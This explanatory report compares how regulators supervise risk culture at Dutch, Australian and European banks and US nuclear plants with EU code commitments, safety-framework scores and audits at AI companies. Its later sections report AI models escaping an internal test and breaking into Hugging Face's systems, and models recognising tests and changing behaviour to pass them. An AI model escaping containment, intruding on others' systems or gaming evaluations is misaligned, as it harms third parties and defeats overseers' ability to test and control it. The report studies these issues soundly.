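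The team starts by reading staff surveys and documents on the bank's business, structure and pay. It then chooses a question, such as whether the executives or the non-executives who oversee them are really in charge. (Dutch financial firms have a separate board for each.) It also picks one major decision, such as an acquisition, and collects the minutes and analyses behind it so that interviewers can ask about something concrete. A director will probably say yes if asked whether the board welcomes disagreement, but has to give an example if asked who opposed last year's acquisition.

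Board members next complete a written assessment of themselves and the board. Some have instead sent a CV or a letter explaining that they don't understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on the assessment. The team may also survey employees at every level, asking, for instance, whether managers follow the organisation's stated values.

The method relies mainly on interviews. The interviewers ask what each person did in the chosen decision, compare this with the person's formal role, and look for gaps between words and actions. On one board, directors used the word "respect" so often that the interviewers asked each of them what it meant. The interviewers concluded that the directors were still getting to know one another and were too polite to criticise, and classed this as a risk.

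Two supervisors attend a board meeting, usually late in the assessment. They pay more attention to how the directors talk than to what they discuss, noting who speaks most, who gets the floor and whether anyone responds to an objection. DNB accepts that a single meeting can't support major conclusions, and uses the visit mainly to check the impression its staff already have.

Each interviewer sorts the evidence alone before the team compares notes, and the team accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it. Supervisors who took no part in the inspection, including some from the Dutch financial markets authority, challenge the findings, and do so again after the team gives its final rating of green, orange or red. Orange means there are serious risks that have usually not yet caused major financial problems. Red means the board can't recognise its own risky behaviour, and DNB demands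 changes at short notice.

DNB prefers to deliver the results in a frank conversation rather than a report, because it wants the directors to accept the problem as their own. The board has to work out the remedy. DNB monitors progress and may come back for more interviews.

### Did the assessed banks change?

By 2015 DNB had carried out more than 50 assessments, and over half of the boards had shown serious cultural problems. DNB believed it had reduced the risks in most cases. It reported that non-executives were holding executives to account more, that boards were consulting control staff earlier, and that some directors had lost their jobs. A consultancy that reviewed the programme was also positive, mostly praising DNB's professionalism and methods. Its review drew on board members of nine institutions, experts and officials, and did not establish that the banks took better risks.

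Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, executives and advisers to banks, and concluded that the programme's tangible effect "remains unproven". They heard of a chief executive who had realised he was wrong for the job but couldn't find a graceful way to leave. DNB persuaded him to go, and he later thanked it. One board member was furious about DNB's report, but two years later the institution had made the proposed changes. In another case, the follow-up found little change and lasting resentment. Several bankers refused to be interviewed, so the study may have missed some of the worst experiences. It may also have missed some successes, since bankers can resent an intervention that worked.

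DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) provides more detailed evidence from 19 banks examined since 2015, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. Most had tried to improve how they made decisions, for example by recording the opinions of control staff. But about half overrated their own risk culture, and about half did not involve control staff and others enough. One bank claimed to take risk management seriously, but its leaders praised only commercial successes and ignored the deals that staff had blocked as too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success mattered more.

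DNB had examined some of these banks several times and described two of them. At first, people at both blamed problems on others and rarely reflected on their own behaviour. Bank A later held sessions on how its boards had handled problems, but heavy workloads and targets still pushed people to act before they understood what was wrong. Bank B became better at looking for root causes, but its managers still talked almost entirely about tasks, and frustrations between colleagues went unresolved.

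This is reasonable evidence that some banks changed, but weak evidence that DNB caused the change. DNB mostly selected banks that already worried it, and some of these would probably have improved anyway, just as people who see a doctor on their worst day tend to feel better a week later. DNB also judged its own work and had no comparison group. If it had listed 40 banks that caused similar concern and examined a random 20 first, it could have compared them with the 20 still waiting.

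DNB also conceded that supervisors may reinforce the habits they criticise. A board that receives detailed questions and urgent demands from its supervisor has a strong incentive to look for a quick fix.

### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) went further and imposed a financial cost on a bank for its poor culture. In August 2017 it announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, then facing a lawsuit over repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering law. A panel of three examined the bank's governance, culture and accountability, and delivered APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) Final Report* (2018) the following April.

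The panel found complacency "from the top down". Years of high profits had made managers less alert to other risks, and they paid little attention to customers' complaints or outside criticism. Malay Mail's *Commonwealth Bank complacent from top down, damning report finds* (2018) lists further faults, including inadequate oversight by the board and a pay system with "little sting" for senior staff. People also focused on following processes rather than on results, so more procedures alone would not have solved the problem.

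Another fault was that colleagues were too collegial. DNB more often worried about boards divided by conflict and status, and over half of its 19 banks showed little cohesion. A supervisor therefore can't assume that harmony means a good culture, because directors may agree either after arguing a question through or because nobody wants to make the meeting unpleasant.

APRA responded by raising Commonwealth Bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). If capital from shareholders costs the bank, say, 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the increase costs it A$50 million a year until APRA is satisfied. APRA (2018) also accepted an enforceable undertaking, a legally binding commitment by the bank to produce a remedial plan. The bank accepted all 35 of the panel's recommendations.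 The consultancy Promontory reported to APRA every quarter on whether the bank was keeping to the plan.

Promontory and the bank later grouped the recommendations into 15 areas, which Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) sets out. Only one is called risk culture. The others include board governance, risk appetite, how the bank deals with known problems, and "three lines of accountability". Accountability and pay share an area, in response to the complaint about pay. The bank also had to balance punishing mistakes against encouraging staff to learn from them. The remedies were mostly structural, although the bank also took a more cultural approach by asking staff to consider whether they should do something as well as whether they could.

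The clearest sign of APRA's own assessment is that it reduced the capital charge. It did so in November 2020, according to the timeline in Commonwealth Bank's *Prudential Inquiry update 13th report* (2021), ten months before Promontory reported that the bank had completed the whole plan. Promontory concluded in January 2026 that the improvements had lasted, after several weeks of meetings with the bank's representatives and visits to some of its risk committees.

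The 2026 review is weaker evidence than APRA's decision because Promontory prepared it for the bank, relied on information from the bank, and was checking whether changes it had itself approved were still in place. Promontory wrote that the real test would be how customers fared, but its summary gives no figures for this. Promontory also warned that the bank's strong profits could make managers complacent again.

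The case shows that a supervisor can start from a cultural diagnosis and get a large bank to reorganise how it handles risk. It can't show whether attitudes changed first or followed the new structure. The capital charge, the plan, the outside reviewer and the bad publicity all came within a few months of one another, so it is also impossible to tell which mattered most.

### The European Central Bank drops its draft guide

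The European Central Bank (ECB) tried to set out its expectations for many banks at once in its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), published that July. It judged that banks had generally not made enough progress since the financial crisis, and promised closer scrutiny and firmer action against those that left known weaknesses unfixed. The draft divided risk culture into a formal side, such as procedures and controls, and a behavioural side, such as how leaders make decisions and communicate. It also called a strong three lines model a key part of governance.

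The guide would not have been legally binding, but the ECB intended it for its own supervisory teams as well as for banks, so that they would all take a similar approach. A bank that departed from it could therefore expect questions, even if it had broken no law.

On 26 June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would replace the draft with a report confined to good practices, planned for the first quarter of 2027. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, explained the decision in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (Elderson, 2026). He had written the foreword to DNB's handbook when he worked there. He mentioned more than 1,000 comments from the consultation. He also said that the European Banking Authority, which writes guidelines for supervisors across the European Union, was revising its guidelines on governance, and that the ECB wanted to wait for these so that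 the two documents would agree. The decision was part of a wider clean-up of about 130 ECB publications, of which the ECB discontinued around 40.

Elderson wrote that banks and others wanted to know how guidance influences supervisors' judgements. He did not list each objection, but his assurances suggest a fear that supervisors would treat advice as law. He stressed that a bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of the good practices, provided its own arrangements suit its risks. Supervisors should not react merely because a bank departs from a guide, and they should explain how a concern relates to the law and to a risk at that bank. The ECB is training its staff to work this way.

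European law still requires supervisors to review banks' "corporate culture and values", as the ECB noted in the draft, so culture supervision in Europe has not ended. Elderson described bad governance as often the earliest and most reliable sign of trouble. Many of the 1,000 comments may have had nothing to do with culture, because the draft also covered the composition of boards, the independence of control staff and the design of risk limits. The ECB is also rewriting guides on licence applications and on-site inspections.

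The decision suggests that general expectations about culture are hard to write in a form that banks will accept. A supervisor who believes that a chief executive silences dissent can still say so, but will have to argue from what could go wrong at that bank, with less help from a list of what the ECB expects of all banks. The episode provides no evidence on whether supervising culture prevents losses.

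### Looking for cultural causes at nuclear plants

Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) start with a fault and work back to its cause. They grade each finding by its importance to safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high). They can also assign it a "cross-cutting" cause, a weakness that might affect many parts of the plant. If enough findings share a cause, inspectors can identify a theme that needs wider attention.

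Until recently inspectors chose from 23 such causes. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) proposed cutting these to three broad areas, to reduce subjectivity and save time choosing a label. The areas are human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether workers feel free to raise concerns. The commissioners approved the change in *Staff Requirements* (2026) and asked NRC staff to reconsider how many findings should count as a theme, or to propose another objective way to identify one.

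When a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position, one inspector might blame a confusing procedure, another a hurried supervisor, and a third the technician's habit of not double-checking. If a plant has six such errors and inspectors divide them equally among these three causes, each cause appears only twice. All six count together if they are classed as human performance. Inspectors should agree more often on this broad heading, but the plant's managers learn much less from it about what to fix.

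The broad areas seem to have some connection with culture. In the survey by Morrow and colleagues, plants with worse safety culture scores tended to have more findings in two of the three areas that year. This gives the labels more support than most measures of bank culture have.

The NRC had other reasons for simplifying. Its *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025) explains that a 2024 law intended to speed up nuclear power required it to review the cross-cutting programme. A presidential order in May 2025 also directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported a proposal that could cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The NRC (2026) adopted a leaner process in March 2026.

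New screening guidance followed on 18 May, under which inspectors no longer report every shortcoming as a finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC says plants must still correct any breach of the rules its inspectors find. But inspectors attach cultural causes to findings, so having fewer minor findings will make a pattern harder to recognise. Serious findings are too rare to make up for the loss. The NRC's staff counted only 84 findings above green across all the country's nuclear plants in the ten years to 2024.

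Another of the 2026 changes may do more for culture than the labels. A white finding no longer counts towards closer oversight if the plant discovered the problem itself, although inspectors still check that the plant has dealt with it. The staff hoped this formal rule would encourage plants to look for their own faults, since being honest about them would bring fewer consequences.

### Judgement, rehearsal and the law

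Critics object that DNB's findings are subjective. DNB replies that people act on their perceptions, whether or not these are accurate, so a supervisor has to study them. It relies on several methods and on challenge from colleagues to limit individual bias. These precautions help if one interviewer dislikes a chief executive, but they help less if all the supervisors share a belief, such as that a dominant chief executive is dangerous.

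DNB avoids defining a good culture, but an adviser to banks told Conley and colleagues that it clearly has views about a bad one. DNB staff tried a numerical measure in an early pilot and dropped it. Some bankers wanted more measurement, while others complained that DNB was already ticking boxes. Supervisors disagree about how far to go. One supervisor quoted by Starling Insights, part of a company that sells tools for monitoring culture, was wary of focusing too much on culture because governance affects how people behave.

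Bankers also complained that DNB looked only at the top. The criticism is fair, given the evidence that immediate managers influence daily conduct more than distant executives do. DNB has since examined some commercial teams and middle managers, but it still spends most of its time on boards.

A board can also rehearse for a meeting that supervisors will observe, though it may not be able to keep up the act. One banker said that his colleagues had agreed to be on their best behaviour but forgot about the observers within five minutes. Another reported DNB's view that a real "macho CEO" could keep up an act for only half an hour. But a chief executive told Conley and colleagues that his board settled its disagreements before the meeting, in case the supervisors mistook them for dysfunction, so the supervisors missed the open argument that DNB hoped to see. Interviews and minutes might reveal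 those earlier disagreements, and DNB is right not to rely on the meeting alone, but directors can prepare for interviews too.

The legal objection is harder to answer. No law forbids a dominant chief executive, so a bank may not know what standard it has failed to meet or how to contest the finding. DNB can also apply pressure through a separate test of whether directors are fit for their posts. Its staff denied any direct link between this test and the culture assessments, although some admitted that concerns might reach the supervisors who handle it. Many bankers assumed they did. One lawyer who advised boards thought this fear explained most of the programme's success, because people don't change without a sanction. If so, the culture assessments owe much of their influence to a formal control.

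Elderson's answer for the ECB is to tie each concern to the law and to a specific risk. This gives a bank something to dispute, but makes it harder for a supervisor to act early, when it has noticed a silent board and nothing has gone wrong yet. APRA had an easier task at Commonwealth Bank, where the failures were already public. Because the bank accepted every recommendation, the case doesn't show whether a court would have upheld an A$1 billion charge for complacency.

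## What AI companies are asked to do about risk culture, and how they score

Europe's supervisors expect banks to look after their risk culture, and the European Union now asks the same of companies that build the most advanced AI models. The request is in Measure 8.3 of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote the July 2025 code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

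### Seven signs of a healthy culture

A company that follows Measure 8.3 promotes a healthy risk culture and makes sure that the people who manage the large-scale risks of its models take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The code gives seven examples of what this looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
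- The people who assess risk have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to do it without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to raise them and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
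- The company does not retaliate, whether by dismissal, legal action or a bad performance review, against people who give the authorities information about these risks that they reasonably believe is true.

The first three closely resemble the indicators that the FSB gave bank supervisors in 2014. The others vary a good deal in how much they reveal. Whether workers use a reporting channel reveals more than whether the company has told them about its whistleblower policy, because a company can tell them with one email a year but can't make them use a channel they distrust.

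The code sets no target for any of the seven signs. It doesn't specify what share of staff should feel comfortable, or how many reports a healthy company would receive. A company doesn't have to show all seven, because they are only examples.

### Culture alongside formal responsibilities

Measure 8.3 is the last of three measures in a single commitment. The first, Measure 8.1, closely follows the three lines model. In effect, the executives who run research or product development are the first line, a separate executive such as a chief risk officer is the second, and a head of internal audit or someone similar is the third. A board committee or another independent body oversees all of them. Small companies can use simpler arrangements. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power.

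The code therefore treats culture as an addition to formal structure. Signatories commit to all three parts, so a company can't offer good survey results as a substitute for having someone monitor its researchers. Compliance is also easier to prove for structure, because the code presumes that a company has complied with Measure 8.1 if it assigns the four responsibilities as described, and there is no similar presumption for culture. The company must also explain in its safety framework how it has divided responsibility, but the code doesn't specifically require the framework to describe the company's culture.

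### Who has signed, and what is binding

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers risk culture. Meta is not on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act more simply by following the code, although this isn't conclusive evidence. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. The code derives its commitment on responsibilities and culture from the Act's broader obligations for the most advanced models, so a company outside the code could argue that it meets those obligations without, for example, surveying its staff.

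The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index's expert reviewers counted enforcement of the AI Act among the real ways to hold companies to account, but warned that enforcement would matter only if regulators were rigorous and companies did not treat the rules as a box-ticking exercise. Measure 8.3 seems especially prone to box-ticking, since a company can easily document a survey or an annual reminder.

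### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, makes part of a speak-up culture compulsory. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it protects certain employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send anyone who reports one monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions. In the EU, companies' duties under the 2019 whistleblower directive apply separately from Measure 8.3.

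SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The wording of a framework also affects whistleblowers, because a precise formal rule can make it easier to speak up. If a framework promises outside testing of every new model, an employee who learns that the company skipped a test can point to a broken promise. If it says only that the company "may" arrange such tests, the employee has to show that skipping one was dangerous. In 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and kept only a statement that it may share unredacted documents with outside testers.

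The law can't remove every reason to stay silent. If only five people ran a test, their manager may be able to guess which of them made an anonymous report about it.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

In the evaluation just mentioned, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Three of its 65 criteria concern culture. For tone from the top, they looked for language showing a strong commitment to managing risk. For risk culture, they looked for a promise to build one or for components such as training and safety drills. For speak-up culture, they looked for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to encourage staff to report breaches. A score of 50% means a framework covers the criterion moderately well, with important gaps.

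The table gives the scores as percentages. The last column is the score for oversight by the board and other governing bodies, which the researchers assessed separately from culture.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average for culture | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 | 50 |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 75 | 58 | 0 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 47 | 0 |
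| NVIDIA | 25 | 75 | 10 | 37 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 10 | 75 | 32 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Amazon | 50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Magic | 25 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Naver | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 45 |
| Cohere | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower for risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. xAI and Anthropic both scored 50%, xAI partly for stating that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic partly for requiring information security training. Neither practice is much evidence that staff take the larger risks seriously.

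The best speak-up provisions were more concrete. Under Anthropic's framework, staff could anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the framework, and reports about that executive could go to board members. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored equally well, but the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write its framework.

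The researchers scored only the companies' published frameworks, and did not visit the companies or interview their staff. They pointed out that a company might do more than it publishes or fail to keep its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the usual model report, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. OpenAI scored only 25% for speak-up culture because its framework doesn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, although its separate public policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation.

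Culture and oversight scores often diverged. xAI came second for culture but scored nothing for oversight, while Naver's documents gave its board a strong role but the company scored almost nothing for culture. Writing that a company takes safety seriously is probably easier than giving a committee power over its executives. Culture also had little effect on the overall results, because its three criteria make up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from 0 to 100% on all three would gain only 2.5 percentage points overall.

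### xAI's fall in the safety index

The summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* uses a wider range of evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies using news reports, test results and a company survey as well as published policies, with evidence up to 3 June. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

The fall doesn't show that xAI's culture got worse, because the reviewers criticised many other things, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and gaps in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

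On whistleblowing, though, the two assessments differ widely. xAI's framework scored 75% for speak-up culture, but the Future of Life Institute gave its whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10. The institute's score also comes mostly from documents and survey answers, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that xAI acts differently from what it writes. The institute rated each policy on 29 points, such as whether the company acknowledges a report within seven days, and gave no marks where it found no information. xAI had made a general promise to protect whistleblowers but published few details. Meta scored 0% for its framework but 4.7 out of 10 for its whistleblowing policy, because the institute counted policies and survey answers that SaferAI had left out. A company's score for culture can therefore depend heavily on which documents the assessor reads and how detailed the questions are.

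The institute assessed conduct separately, under the heading of reporting culture, by looking at how companies had treated people who raised concerns, whether they enforced non-disparagement agreements, and why safety staff had left. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

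Public disputes are also an imperfect guide to culture. The evidence given to reviewers included a Google employee's allegation of retaliation, but a tribunal had dismissed all three of her claims. The institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and Mistral came last in the index despite having signed the whole EU code. Staff at these companies may have had no complaints, or they may have kept quiet, and the reviewers disagreed about how to treat such companies.

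Ideally, the institute would like to see at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. Its evidence on reporting culture includes no such survey from any of the nine companies. All nine also scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking what happens to reports. Outsiders therefore know least about two of the most informative signs in Measure 8.3, the survey results and the use of reporting channels. The EU's AI Office may be able to find out more, because signatories must keep records and show them to the office on request. The institute acknowledged that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

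### What auditors could learn from staff

An auditor with access to a company's staff and internal records could check some of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. The auditors would look for formal gaps in governance, such as a missing policy, and informal ones, such as a habit of cutting corners that comes up in staff interviews.

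Suppose a company requires its head of evaluations to sign a form before each release. Its records show ten releases and ten signatures, so someone who reads only the documents would find nothing wrong. But in interviews, evaluators say that for three of the releases they received the final model the night before a launch that executives had already announced. Those three signatures are weak evidence that the final model was properly tested, even though the company followed its rule every time. An auditor can check the evaluators' accounts against the dates in the test logs.

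How much auditors could discover would depend on the depth of the audit, for which Brundage and colleagues defined four levels:

- At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one AI system and ask key staff about reporting lines. They mostly take the company's word for how it works.
- At the second, they spend months comparing policies with practice, using decision records and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff.
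- At the third, they stay for several years, can interview anyone relevant, see internal messages about safety and formally assess the safety culture across departments.
- At the fourth, they also look for deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden work.

Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the others. They recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so a full assessment of safety culture would come later. They thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

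A second-level audit would reveal more about culture than either set of scores, because auditors could ask who objected to a particular release and what happened next, much as DNB questions bank directors about a past decision. But auditors would sample only some decisions, and they could miss a problem that managers had worked to hide. They might also have a reason to be lenient, because companies could pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues would require someone else to pay only from the third level upwards.

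## Can staff belief in AI risk replace formal controls?

An AI company's staff are present for nearly all of its decisions, while outside auditors would see only a sample. Staff who sincerely believe their work could cause a catastrophe may do much of what a second line of defence does without being told to. Banking is a poor test of this idea because few traders believe, as some researchers at the leading AI companies do, that their work might kill everyone.

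### Why belief might do the work of a rule

A researcher who only follows a procedure will run the listed tests and stop, whereas one who is frightened of the model has a reason to try unlisted tests, report a strange result before anyone asks, and resign if managers ignore it. An organisation can use Simons's belief systems, which consist of documents and meetings, to try to produce such researchers, but it cannot guarantee success.

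The threat to resign carries weight because good researchers are scarce. An OpenAI investor told Curi (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026) that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, making them more expensive to lose than almost any bank risk officer has been.

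Rules for a new technology also tend to lag behind what the people building it know. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI had rated Sol's hacking ability "High". Its safety framework requires safeguards before release at that level, and during development only at the next level, "Critical". The company later acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Someone working on those runs could have noticed the gap before anyone wrote a rule to close it.

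But OpenAI also employed safety researchers in July, and the models got out anyway.

### From a worry to a safer decision

Suppose an evaluator suspects, three days before a model's release, that the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. Her suspicion will change the release only if she can get the evidence, has time to examine it, can reach someone who can stop the release, is safe from punishment, and has more reason to speak than to keep quiet.

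Staff belief in AI risk probably helps most with gathering evidence. If each evaluator has a 30% chance of spotting a fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten working independently will spot it. But they may all share a blind spot. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises an Axios investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found researchers concerned that models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. If a model hides the same fault from everyone, a more anxious team won't necessarily find it.

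Belief in AI risk may lead an evaluator to work through the night, but it does less to ensure there is enough time for testing. If the right experiment takes two weeks and the launch is planned for Friday, someone has to postpone the launch.

Staff who believe in AI risk need authority to act on that belief. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders could therefore reject a recommendation even if the group were unanimous, well informed and frightened. Under OpenAI's newer monitoring rules, by contrast, when an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity without having to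 persuade an executive first.

An evaluator who has all the evidence may still lack protection or have the wrong incentives. She may fear for her job, or own shares that would lose value if the launch were delayed. Fear of a catastrophe can outweigh both, but a company that relies on this needs unusually brave employees.

A rough calculation shows why the weakest condition matters so much. If each of the five conditions independently holds 80% of the time, all five hold together only 33% of the time. If authority instead holds only 20% of the time, the figure drops to 8%. Staff vigilant enough to always have the evidence would raise that only to 10%, while restoring authority to 80% would bring it back to 33%. The conditions aren't really independent, since people who feel safe will probably share more evidence, but stronger belief would still do little to make up for the lack of a veto.

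### Anthropic after growth and a stock market listing

Anthropic is the obvious company to study for the effects of staff belief in AI risk. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former staff say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the community of people worried about AI risk.

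The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. By that month it had more than 5,000 employees. If its first 200 staff had all joined out of concern about AI, they would make up at most 4% of that workforce.

Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Anthropic wanted to show that a developer could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies would compete on safety too.

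Neither account includes any measurements. Concern about AI risk could also weaken unevenly, just as risk culture is uneven within banks. Safety teams might stay as worried as ever while sales teams hardly think about the risk. That would matter less if the safety teams could stop a launch.

Anthropic may also be finding it harder to hire people who already believe in AI risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. If people who fear AI stop applying to Anthropic, it will have to convince new staff of a risk that earlier hires already believed in when they joined.

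Shareholdings also put pressure on staff. A researcher with $5 million of shares loses $100,000 if they delay a launch and the share price falls 2% as a result. In Sheedy and colleagues' experiment, finance professionals broke a risk limit more often when their pay depended on profit, even though the sums were much smaller. Wealth can also reduce the pressure, because someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign.

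After the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised not to speed up training or release until the company was confident enough in its models' safety, and not to give in to pressure from business or politicians. The New Voice of Ukraine, which reported the promise, doesn't say who would judge whether that confidence was enough.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned in a series of posts on X, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon later said he had left two months before his shares would have vested. In his case, at least, the prospect of shares did not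 outweigh his fear of what the companies were doing.

Coxon wasn't an ideal witness to Anthropic's safety work. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that he had reportedly joined only in July, and that he worked on the first stage of training models, not on making them safe. His colleagues' responses are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also admitted the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

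A senior employee who can write that in public probably works somewhere with a fairly healthy speak-up culture. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, while Amodei's newly published essay on slowing down specified that he did not mean halting training. The resignation led to a great deal of agreement, but there is no sign that it stopped any particular piece of work.

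If the most worried staff resign first, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the company's plans and may object less in the next dispute.

### "Better us than others"

Coxon wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but was caught in a race, because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This reasoning is a more serious problem for the case for relying on staff belief than growth or money, because it affects people whose concern is sincere.

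Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's staff think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if their company develops superintelligence first and 20% if a rival does. If Anthropic races, it and the rival are equally likely to win, so the overall risk is 15%. If it pauses, the rival's chance of winning rises to 80%, and the overall risk rises to 18%. Staff who sincerely fear a catastrophe would therefore keep racing.

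Suppose that Anthropic's racing also makes everyone hurry, which adds 5 percentage points to the danger whoever wins. Racing then carries a 20% risk, so pausing, still at 18%, is safer. Nobody can measure any of these numbers, so the decision depends on guesses about how careful each company is and how much it provokes the others. In the nuclear survey by Morrow and colleagues, staff rated their own commitment to safety much higher than their managers'. A company's belief that it is twice as safe as its rivals deserves similar suspicion, especially as the rivals' staff can make the same calculation in their own favour.

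Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came to include a version of this argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

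Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the whole industry should do, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. The new version also introduced a roadmap for safety work and a system of risk reports, with provisions for publication and outside review. Anthropic (2026) said the changes were meant to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

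That explanation may be right. A promise that lets a reckless competitor take the lead isn't obviously safe, and outside review could reveal problems that the old policy would have missed. But the original promise would have applied even if Anthropic's leaders were convinced that pausing was a mistake, which is when a formal control matters most.

### Protests and dismissals in autumn 2026

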